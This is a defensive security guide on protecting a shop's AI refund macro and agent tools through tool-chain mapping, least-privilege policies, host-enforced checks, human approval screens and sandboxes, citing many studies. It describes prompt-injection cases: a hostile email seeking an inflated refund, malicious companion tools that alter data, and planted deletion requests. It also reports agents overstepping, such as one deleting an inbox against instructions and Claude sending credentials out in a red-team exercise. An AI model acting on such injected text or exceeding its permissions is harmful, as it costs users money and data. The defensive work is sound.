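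The path from the customer's email to the payment is short, because the model reads the email and its response supplies `refund_amount`. The path to the mail tool is less obvious. Suppose the reply template includes the home address from the order record. Someone could write in with another customer's order number, get their own email address into `reply_cc`, and receive that customer's home address. Neither tool looks dangerous alone, because the lookup only reads records and the mail tool normally sends customers information they already have.

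Invariant Labs uses a quick test for leaks of this kind, known as the lethal trifecta: untrusted instructions, sensitive data and a way to send data out. The refund macro has all three. The test covers only leaks, so it would miss the 4,250-dollar payment, which needs no private data.

One more arrow on the map leads out of the macro. If the bookkeeper's quarterly report uses a model to read the spreadsheet's reason column, a customer's words will reach that model weeks after the refund, and a map that ended at the macro's last line would omit this path.

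### Leaks without an attacker

Private data can also travel along these arrows without an attack. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials where agents would come across them, then gave five models routine tasks on eight MCP servers. Some tasks asked only for something derived from the data, such as a summary or a script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. Depending on the model, credentials still spread in 11.5 to 41.3 per cent of those runs.

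For GPT-5.4, the leak rate ranged from zero to 74.4 per cent across nine kinds of source and sink. Across all the models, the kind of source and sink predicted leaks better than the choice of model, so it makes sense to map the tools before looking for a model that leaks less. Prompts that told the agent to protect credentials cut the rate to 0.3 per cent in the best case, but their effectiveness varied between models.

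### How the work grows

A system with n tools has n(n−1) ordered pairs, because whether A can feed B must be checked separately from whether B can feed A. Four tools give 12 pairs, and 20 tools give 380. At five minutes a pair, reviewing four tools takes an hour and reviewing 20 takes almost 32 hours. A twenty-first tool would add another 40 pairs.

Checking every possible set of tools would take far more work, since 20 tools form over a million sets. Checking pairs is enough to draw the map, because longer chains are made of the same arrows. Software can also do a first pass. Zha and colleagues had a model judge the 462 pairs on a server with 22 tools, which cost about 0.04 cents per pair, or roughly 19 cents in total.

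Most of the paths such a search finds may be harmless. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three tools that contain the same shell command. The first passes the agent's input to the command, the second replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third accepts only values on an allowlist. A search for dangerous commands would flag all three.

Cui's scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent code. It found evidence that an agent-facing or outside source could influence 9,821 of them, and signs of a guard on 3,075. Cui also reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviours. Of these, 20 had guards that held under the test conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. That set is too small to give a general rate, but it shows why the map should record guards as well as arrows. The scanner can detect a guard but not whether it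 works, so the developer still has to test it by running the chain.

### SCAN-MCP's survey of 10,121 servers

Zha and colleagues automated most of this procedure in SCAN-MCP, a scanner they described in November 2026. It first finds the code behind each tool on a server. A language model then lists each tool's sources and sinks, and judges for every ordered pair of tools whether the first could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules keep only the chains that start with untrusted input, end in a harmful sink, include at least one data transfer and contain no more than four tools. For each remaining candidate, a model writes the calls an attacker would make and names a visible effect they should have, such as a new file.

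The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They then sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports from those servers in isolated virtual machines.

| | Reports from all servers | Reports tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Tool chains | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 |

They also ran only the last tool from each of the 19 confirmed chains, with the same starting state and privileges, and the harmful effect never occurred. This is the study's best evidence that the danger came from the combination. Three existing scanners, which judge tools separately, reported no chains on the same 100 servers. A model that just read the raw code found six of the 19.

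The 27,123 reports are not confirmed flaws, and the confirmation rate from the sample may not hold for the rest. All 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 30.9 per cent of the chain reports but none of the 20 the researchers tested. The corpus dates from April to July 2025, so many of the servers will have changed.

SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server. It would have missed the combination of the Git and filesystem servers, and it would miss every chain in the refund macro if the shop's four tools each came from a different server.

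The scanner's filters also discard real flaws. Without them, it produced 519 reports on the sample instead of 150, and the researchers confirmed 168 instead of 124. The filters therefore removed 44 findings that could be confirmed, including eight chains. That loss is reasonable in a survey of 90,200 tools, where false alarms would overwhelm the analysts. A team with four tools has time to investigate a few false alarms and should keep any arrow it is unsure about.

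Chains made up only 15 per cent of the confirmed flaws in this sample. In 20 open-source agent applications, however, Wu and colleagues found that 302 of the 365 flaws they confirmed, or 83 per cent, needed more than one tool. Those applications averaged about 50 tools, whereas most MCP servers have fewer than ten, and Wu and colleagues designed their search around chains. The share of flaws that involve chains therefore probably depends a good deal on the system's size and the search method.

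### Tools that attach themselves to others

SCAN-MCP assumes that the servers are honest. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) considers what happens when one tool in the collection is malicious. A model chooses tools by their descriptions, so a malicious tool can get called if its description says it helps a popular one. In one of the paper's examples, a tool is described as preparing the comma-separated input that a YouTube search tool needs. It does so, but when the user searches for a particular political candidate, it changes the query to look for a scandal. Another tool is described as validating stock-market data, but it raises the prices by 10 per cent.

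The researchers call the two kinds of harm cross-tool harvesting and polluting. A harvesting tool collects data from the task or from other tools, usually by requesting it as an argument. A polluting tool alters another tool's input or output.

They built a program that generates a malicious companion for any given tool, and tried it on 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex libraries. Agents called the companion alongside 50 of the tools, and it harvested data in 48 cases and polluted data in 45. An attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of five attempts. An agent using one of those 50 tools could therefore be made to call a hostile tool as well, even if the original tool has no bugs of its own.

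The main tests used GPT-4o. The companion tools misled two other models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-OSS, less often, and the researchers suggest that weaker models are worse at identifying how the tools relate. If so, a more capable model might be easier to mislead this way, but they didn't test current ones. Four existing defences, including a detector of injected prompts, made little consistent difference in a trial on ten tools. The companion's output looks like ordinary data for the task, so a detector has little to flag.

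A fixed macro's model never chooses a tool, but the same sort of description could still mislead the developer into adding a tool such as a "refund validator" that receives the order record and returns an amount. In the other two forms, a new third-party tool could receive anything in the model's context, so the map should start with arrows between it and every other tool. The developer can erase an arrow after finding a reason the data can't travel that way.

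### Breaking a path

Once the map shows a path from untrusted input to a harmful sink, the developer can remove a tool, split the macro, or add a check between two steps on that path.

Removing a tool is best when the job doesn't need it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of one of the Git server's flaws, notes that the fix was to remove the tool that created repositories, because the server was only meant to work on existing ones. In the refund macro, the developer can delete the `reply_cc` field, because refunds don't need copied replies and a stranger could use the field to obtain a customer's address. When the macro needs a tool, permission rules can limit what the tool accepts.

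Splitting means giving the tools in a dangerous combination to separate programs with separate credentials. For example, the bookkeeper's report could read the spreadsheet but have no way to send mail, so a customer's words in the reason column couldn't make it email anything to a stranger. This works only if nothing carries data from one program to the other. Cyata recommends auditing which servers run together, but that audit has to include shared storage. Putting the file-writing and command-running tools on different servers wouldn't help if both used the same folder.

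Some arrows have to stay, and the data passing along them needs to be checked. In the write-then-run chain, the command tool would have to refuse any file that the other tool wrote, which requires a provenance label or some other record of where the file came from. A longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't help, because the dangerous text is in the file. In the refund macro, the host can check the amount against the order record and confirm that the email came from the address on the order. The best place for a check is usually just before the sink, where it covers every path that ends there, including any that the developer failed to draw.

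The shop needs to recheck the map whenever it adds or updates a tool. Li, Cui and colleagues also show that a tool can fetch its description from its maker's server while it runs, so a description that passed review last month may be different today even if the shop has installed nothing new.

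## Limiting the tools, arguments and credentials a macro can use

A tool kept after the review of the map usually offers far more than the macro needs. The shop's payment service can refund an order, but the same account may also let a program change where the shop's takings are paid. The principle of least privilege is that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains little.

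*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what its arguments may be, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. For a macro, this becomes a procedure:

1. List the calls that the task makes, and remove every other tool.
2. Have the host fill in each argument it already knows, so that the model can't choose it.
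3. Give each remaining argument a range or an allowlist.
4. Limit how often each tool may run and how much it may spend, per order and per day.
5. Cut each result down to the fields that later steps use.
6. End every permission when the run ends.
7. Refuse anything that no rule allows.

Step 5 prevents the home address leak described earlier. If the order lookup returns only the product, the total and the customer's email address, the reply can't include the home address, whatever the template contains.

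### The refund macro's policy

The shop's developer might write the policy like this:

```
allow only: lookup_order, refund, send_mail, add_row

at the start of the run:
    order = lookup_order(order_id from the model)
    if there is no such order: refuse and stop

before refund:
    amount = refund_amount from the model
    require 0 < amount <= order.total
    require no earlier refund on this order
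    if amount > 200, or today's refunds + amount > 2000:
        stop and pass the case to staff
    mark this order as refunded
    pay, with "refund-" + order.id as the request's key

before send_mail:
    recipient = order.email
    no copies, one message per run

before add_row:
    refunds sheet only, one row per run

if any check fails or cannot finish: refuse
after two minutes: end the run and its permissions
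```

The host rejects the $4,250 refund because order A1043 cost $42.50. It never reads an address from the model's response, so it doesn't send the "auditor" a copy of the reply.

Checking for an earlier refund and marking the order have to be a single database operation. Otherwise, two copies of the same email processed at the same moment could both pass the check and each trigger a refund. The idempotency key lets the payment service recognise a repeated request if the host retries after a timeout.

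How the amount check is written also matters. Mellafe Zuvic built a similar gate called ScopeGate, which checks the tool's name, the permitted argument values, a ceiling on money and the presence of a request key, and refuses everything else. An early prototype let through an amount of NaN ("not a number") because it checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, and that comparison is false for NaN. The repaired version requires the amount to be an ordinary number within the range. It blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal.

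Even if an attacker controls everything the model returns, the limits cap the macro's payouts at 2,000 dollars a day, and only people who bought something can receive them. Without the daily limit, a shop with 5,000 recent orders averaging 60 dollars could lose 300,000 dollars. The policy can't establish whether a kettle really arrived cracked. It also doesn't check that the order belongs to the person who wrote in, which is left to validation.

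These limits will also hold up some honest customers. Someone who returns one mug in May and another from the same order in June will hit the one-refund rule and have to wait for staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting false refusals like this one, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

### Why the host has to enforce it

Putting the policy in the prompt ("Never refund more than the order total") is easier but less reliable, because the model would read it in the same context as the hostile email and might follow either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

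*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how models respond to planted records containing requests to delete files. GPT-5.5 never complied when the record carried headings such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" and "OVERRIDE". It made the deletion call in 84 per cent of trials when the record calmly described routine maintenance, and in every trial when the record presented the deletion as a consensus. Within 50 queries, an attacking model also found a wording that defeated GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence every time. Claude Sonnet 5 withstood 900 queries from a similar attacker, so prompt defences can help, but the shop would have to retest them with every model and every update.

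Leong instead proposes a capability token, a short-lived signed permission that specifies an action and where it applies. The software that runs the tools checks for a valid token before each high-risk call. In one test, the context contained a forged record and no token had been issued. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The token check blocked every attempt.

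That result would have been zero whatever the models did, because the check refuses any call without a token and the attacker had none. It shows that the check works as designed but provides no evidence about the models' resistance. Leong first published the study in August 2026 and revised it in October, warning readers not to cite the first version's headline results. The attempt rates are also close to a worst case, because they come from one attack wording. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was between 1.21 and 20.2 per cent, depending on which deletion calls counted.

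In a later, harder test of the check, the host held a token to delete files in one folder, and three models received a validly signed record containing a request to delete things. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and the check refused every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that pointed elsewhere. A simpler check that only compared the text of the path with the folder's name would have allowed all 34.

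However, when the record named a target inside the folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The token permitted the deletion, and the check could not detect that it was unwanted. A false claim for $42.50 on order A1043 would get past the refund policy in the same way.

### Progent: a policy written for each task

The refund policy can stay fixed because the task never changes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose tasks vary, so nobody could write every policy in advance.

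A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern. When the agent makes a call, ordinary code checks the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and blocks the call if no rule matches. The agent normally gets an error message explaining the refusal, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

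A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before reading anything an attacker could have planted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule allowing the agent to send email, so the call fails.

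A hostile message might persuade the model to add such a rule. Progent therefore passes each proposed policy to a solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one refused. Otherwise, it needs approval, either by a person or through a setting the user has chosen.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that handle banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These runs approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection came from rules written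 before the agent read any untrusted text. When a careful person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero, and 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to loosen the limits. The solver largely addresses the second problem, as long as whoever approves the expansions reads them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about tool calls would catch them. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, although the results were similar with several other models.

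The developer can write the refund macro's rules once and never let a model change them. Progent's method is better suited to the bookkeeper's one-off questions, which each need different tools.

### MiniScope: permissions derived from a service's own scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permission groups that online services already publish, so no one has to write a policy. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without knowing the password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a set of operations, such as reading a calendar.

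MiniScope uses the service's documentation to determine which operations each scope permits, and ranks one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more. The scopes' names are an unreliable guide to what they permit. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one scope, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can produce a wasteful combination.

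MiniScope therefore chooses which scopes to request by solving a small optimisation problem. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. For each scope s, x_s is 1 if MiniScope requests it and 0 if not, and cost(s) is the number of operations the scope permits. The solver minimises Σ cost(s)·x_s, subject to the chosen scopes covering every planned call. The user can then allow the new scopes once, for the session or always, or refuse them. The agent gets a session token that only MiniScope accepts. At each call, MiniScope checks the operation against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes.

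This added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in only 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools required 32. It could have changed or deleted emails, although its interface advertised read-only access.

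Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops, so their results can't be compared with Progent's. MiniScope also doesn't check arguments, so like Dunkel's permission labels it can't limit the size of a refund. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the solver's answer is the only one possible. Two sets of scopes could rank equally under the solver's objective but expose quite different data, and a person might well prefer one of them.

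### Systems from 2026

Several newer systems set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. The host caps permissions for the whole task before the agent opens the code it will work on, and any helper agent's permissions must stay within that cap. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) makes a plan once, from the user's request and the tool list. Code then compares each call with the plan and sends only the calls it flags to a reasoning model, so routine checks take little compute. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written rules into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before use.

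*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system. Its agent runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that gives the agent a channel only to the functions its task needs. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack tests, GPT-4o-mini was fooled into attempting 2,095 calls to functions it had no access to, and the kernel blocked every one. The permissions came from the benchmark's own solution to each task, so the test shows how well correct permissions are enforced, but not whether people would write them correctly.

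*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) relies more on judging each action. The system deciphers disguised shell commands, checks for dangerous sequences, and then allows the action, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. It chose the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of Yang's 300 test scenarios. That accuracy is useful for spotting strange commands, but a payment step needs a limit that is always enforced.

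Removing a tool also prevents the model from choosing it when a less powerful one would do, a mistake that models often make. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents made this mistake more than 30 per cent of the time.

### Credentials

The policy works only if every call goes through the host. If a faulty library or a stolen key lets someone contact the payment service directly, only the limits on the credential still apply. Each tool should therefore have its own credential, restricted as tightly as the service allows.

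| Tool | The credential should allow | It should not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reading one order at a time | Listing customers, changing orders |
| Payment | Refunds up to 200 dollars | Payouts, changes to bank details |
| Mail | Sending from the refunds address | Reading the mailbox |
| Spreadsheet | Adding rows to one sheet | Opening or sharing other files |

Some services don't offer permissions this fine, so the host has to enforce the limits itself. The host should also keep credentials outside any sandbox that runs generated code. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for giving an agent the credentials its current task needs, rather than all those its role might ever need, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Noyan's design also prohibits certain combinations of permissions, which could prevent an agent from using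 both a tool that reads private records and one that sends mail.

Credentials should expire soon after the run. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes whether each call had permission from whether the permission outlasted the need for it. Someone who finds a five-minute token in a log the next day can't use it. But a short expiry doesn't protect against the hostile email, because that attack takes only a few seconds.

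A macro that works for a particular person should use that person's permissions. AWS lists losing the user's identity on the way to the tool as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's own permissions and the service can't apply the user's limits. The bookkeeper's report macro should therefore read only what the bookkeeper may read. A customer asking for a refund has no account in the shop's systems, so the refund macro needs its own identity, with access limited to its four tasks, and the host has to tie each run to a single order. Microsoft (2026) likewise recommends a managed identity, which the cloud platform issues and maintains, with a role that grants as few permissions as possible.

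MCP had no authorisation standard until its March 2025 revision added one that uses OAuth. The June 2025 revision required an application to name the server that a token is for, and prohibited servers from passing that token on to other services. A token for the spreadsheet server should therefore be useless at the payment server, even if the spreadsheet server's operator is dishonest. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* explains, the protocol now also recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed. When a macro runs unattended, no one is there to approve such a request, so the shop should settle the macro's scopes beforehand and have it stop if it needs more.

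### When to ask a person

If a refund needs approval, the macro has to stop and hand over the case.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software refuses the clearly dangerous ones, allows the harmless ones, and asks a person about the rest. In the shop's case, the software can always refuse a refund larger than the order total. A valid refund of 350 dollars needs a person's judgement, because the money is hard to recover and the customer may have a good case. If the shop handles 300 refunds a week and 4 per cent are above the 200-dollar limit, a person will have to review 12 of them under that rule, rather than all 300.

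The person approving an action also needs enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

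| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

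People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information. It is less certain that rearranging the information helped, since the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

For a $350 refund, the shop's screen should show the order total, any earlier refunds, the customer's own words and the limit that stopped the run. The approval should cover that exact amount and order, so neither can change between the click and the payment.

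People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. More worryingly, in a test described by the software blog Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had set the software to approve everything automatically.

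The usual approach is to limit what an action can do, then ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84 per cent. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring.

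Asking people for approval less often isn't enough on its own. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the out-of-task actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the out-of-task actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The shop's policy should therefore refuse outright any action known in advance to be unacceptable, and keep "pass the case to staff" for cases that staff can judge.

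### Microsoft's block on Office macros

Microsoft Office macros are small programs stored inside documents. For years, Office asked readers to click a button before a downloaded document's macros could run, and attackers wrote documents designed to persuade people to click it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default, without offering that button.

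The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Office's block on macros in downloaded documents hadn't reached most users by then, so many attackers seem to have switched methods as soon as they knew it was coming. Over the same period, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, such as ISO and RAR archives, rose by nearly 175 per cent. Office recognised downloaded documents by a mark that Windows attaches to files from the internet, and documents inside containers often didn't carry it.

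The refund macro would have a similar gap if staff used a separate script for goodwill payments. An attacker who could reach that script would bypass the host's policy. If the payment service allows it, the shop should also set a daily limit on the payment account, which would cover both programs.

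## Running the macro and its tools in a sandbox

A sandbox stops code running on the same machine as the host from reading the payment key in the host's files or opening its own connection to the payment service. Either could let the code get around the refund policy.

Vanna.AI, a library that lets users query a database in ordinary language, shows what can happen without a sandbox. A model turns the user's question into a database query, and the library charts the results. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* says the security company's researchers were looking for SQL injection when they found a flaw in the charting step. A model wrote new plotting code for each question and the library ran it directly, so a carefully worded question could make it run any Python program. NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that charts were on by default.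 According to The Stack, the maintainer later added a guide to hardening the library.

The shop's bookkeeper could run into the same problem by asking for a chart of last quarter's refunds, because the model may read what customers wrote in the reason column before it writes the plotting code. That code needs only the refund figures and a way to return an image. If its sandbox contained nothing else, hostile code could spoil the chart but couldn't read the payment key or send customers' details to anyone.

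### What each boundary shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host system the code inside them still uses. A bug in any shared part could let that code escape.

A restricted interpreter shares the most with the host because it runs the generated code inside the host's own process (the same running program), with the dangerous functions removed. It starts instantly and takes almost no extra memory, but the memory it shares with the host may contain the host's credentials. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that people can usually bypass restricted Python interpreters and filters that search code for forbidden words, because Python has so many indirect ways to reach a function.

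An isolate is a separate instance of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Many isolates can share one process, and V8 keeps their memory apart. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, puts an isolate's start-up time at a few milliseconds and its memory at a few megabytes, compared with hundreds of each for a container. All three work for Cloudflare, which sells isolates, so these are the vendor's own figures. They acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around its isolates and installs V8's security patches within hours. A shop that ran isolates on its server would have to keep up with those patches itself.

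WebAssembly is an instruction format that runs in a small virtual machine with its own memory. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes it in general terms as quick to start and nearly as fast as ordinary code. Developers have to compile their programs for it, but Python is already available as Pyodide, which can load Plotly, the charting library that Vanna.AI used. NVIDIA suggests running the plotting code in the user's browser instead of on the server. This would work well for the bookkeeper's chart. A web page can normally contact other sites, though, so the shop would also have to block the page's outgoing requests before giving it customer data.

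A process sandbox uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to block a program from using any files or connections that aren't on an allowlist. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for Linux that needs no administrator rights. The sandbox is quick and runs ordinary programs, but a flaw in the kernel could defeat it, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

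A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one server. The container product reported the same kernel version as the host, so any flaw in the host's kernel was also present inside the container. The three microVM products each had their own kernel.

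gVisor goes between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, and answers most of them itself. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a small data-analysis job in Python, the container made 62 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 41, and Firecracker, a widely used microVM, made 13. The fewer kinds of call that get through, the less of the host's kernel is exposed. Some programs run more slowly under gVisor, or not at all.

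A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that code inside it uses its own small kernel and would have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely, a Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, excluding what the programs inside need. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system built on Firecracker, reports start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Anthropic also cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

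| Boundary | Shared with the host | Start-up | Memory | What it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | Process, memory and kernel | None | Almost none | Part of one language |
| V8 isolate | Process and kernel | A few ms (vendor's figure) | A few MB (vendor's figure) | JavaScript; Python more slowly |
| WebAssembly | Usually process and kernel | Short | Small | Programs compiled for it |
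| Process sandbox | Kernel | 6 to 30 ms (makers' figures) | Little beyond the program's own | Most Linux programs |
| Container | Kernel | About 300 ms | Hundreds of MB (a competitor's figure) | Nearly all Linux programs |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | About 200 ms | A container's, plus gVisor's own | Most Linux programs |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | About 100 ms | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest's own | Linux programs, on machines that support virtualisation |

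The start-up times in the last four rows come from Wang and Zheng's comparison. They timed only Sandlock and Docker (the best-known container software), so the other figures are rough and don't show that adding gVisor makes a container start sooner.

Loading libraries and data takes extra time. *Readie* (2026) shortens this step by restoring a saved copy of memory in which the libraries are already loaded. Speed matters much less to the shop than to a company that runs code for millions of users. At 300 refunds a week, a sandbox that takes 300 milliseconds to start adds 90 seconds of waiting over the week. The shop can therefore use gVisor or a microVM for anything it runs in Python. For small JavaScript programs, it could rent isolates from a company that keeps them patched.

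### Setting up the sandbox

Even a microVM offers little protection if it contains the payment key and has unrestricted internet access. The developer can set up any of these sandboxes in the same order.

1. **Deny everything.** Start with no files, network access or credentials, and add only what the task fails without.
2. **Mount only the files it needs.** To mount a folder is to make it visible inside the sandbox. Make it read-only where possible, and check it for stored passwords first, since code that can't change a password file can still read it. Put temporary files in a folder that exists only in memory.
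3. **Block egress.** If the code must contact something outside, allow named destinations through a proxy, a program on the host that forwards requests.
4. **Keep the credentials on the host.** The host attaches them to requests that it has approved.
5. **Cap time, memory, processes and tool calls.** When the code reaches a cap, stop it and treat the run as failed.
6. **Destroy the environment after each run.** Copy out the result, then delete the rest.

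A permitted folder may contain links that point outside it, as in Leong's test, so the sandbox has to resolve each link before it checks the path.

Caps guard against mistakes as well as attacks. A limit on reruns would have stopped the endless loop in Felendler and colleagues' second demonstration. Sandlock enforces its memory cap by watching a program's requests for memory, which Wang and Zheng consider sufficient for buggy code. They recommend cgroups, the Linux kernel's own resource limits, against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine.

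The last step is the easiest to skip. Varda and colleagues note that developers are tempted to reuse a container for several tasks because containers are slow to start. In the refund macro, one customer's email could then still be in the container when the next customer's arrives, along with anything a hostile attachment had changed.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues in its post on sandboxing in Claude Code that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. For example, suppose the shop's spreadsheet add-on can read only the row for the current refund but can connect to any address. It could still send the customer's order and complaint from that row anywhere.

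If sandboxed code has no network access but can write to any file on the host, it could still get a connection by changing the sandbox's settings or a script that the host will later run with full access.

Having both limits also helps the shop when one has a gap, because the other can still stop an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from Claude's own user, so a detector of injected text had nothing unusual to find. A file limit would have prevented Claude from reading the credentials, and a network limit would have blocked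 the request that sent them.

### What an approved destination allows

Blocking all outbound network traffic is the simplest network rule to get right. Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a single setting that does this for an isolate, leaving it only the host functions that the developer passes in, such as `lookup_order`. A container can similarly have no network connection except a socket (a private channel on the same machine) leading to a proxy on the host. Programs that ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly then fail instead of leaking data.

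Code in the sandbox may be able to get around an allowlist of domains by disguising where a request is going, because a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the destination name the code gives it. Data can also leak through a permitted domain. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload a user's other files to a stranger's account with a service on the allowlist. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. Its repaired proxy requires requests to carry the token issued for that session, so they can't go to anyone else's account.

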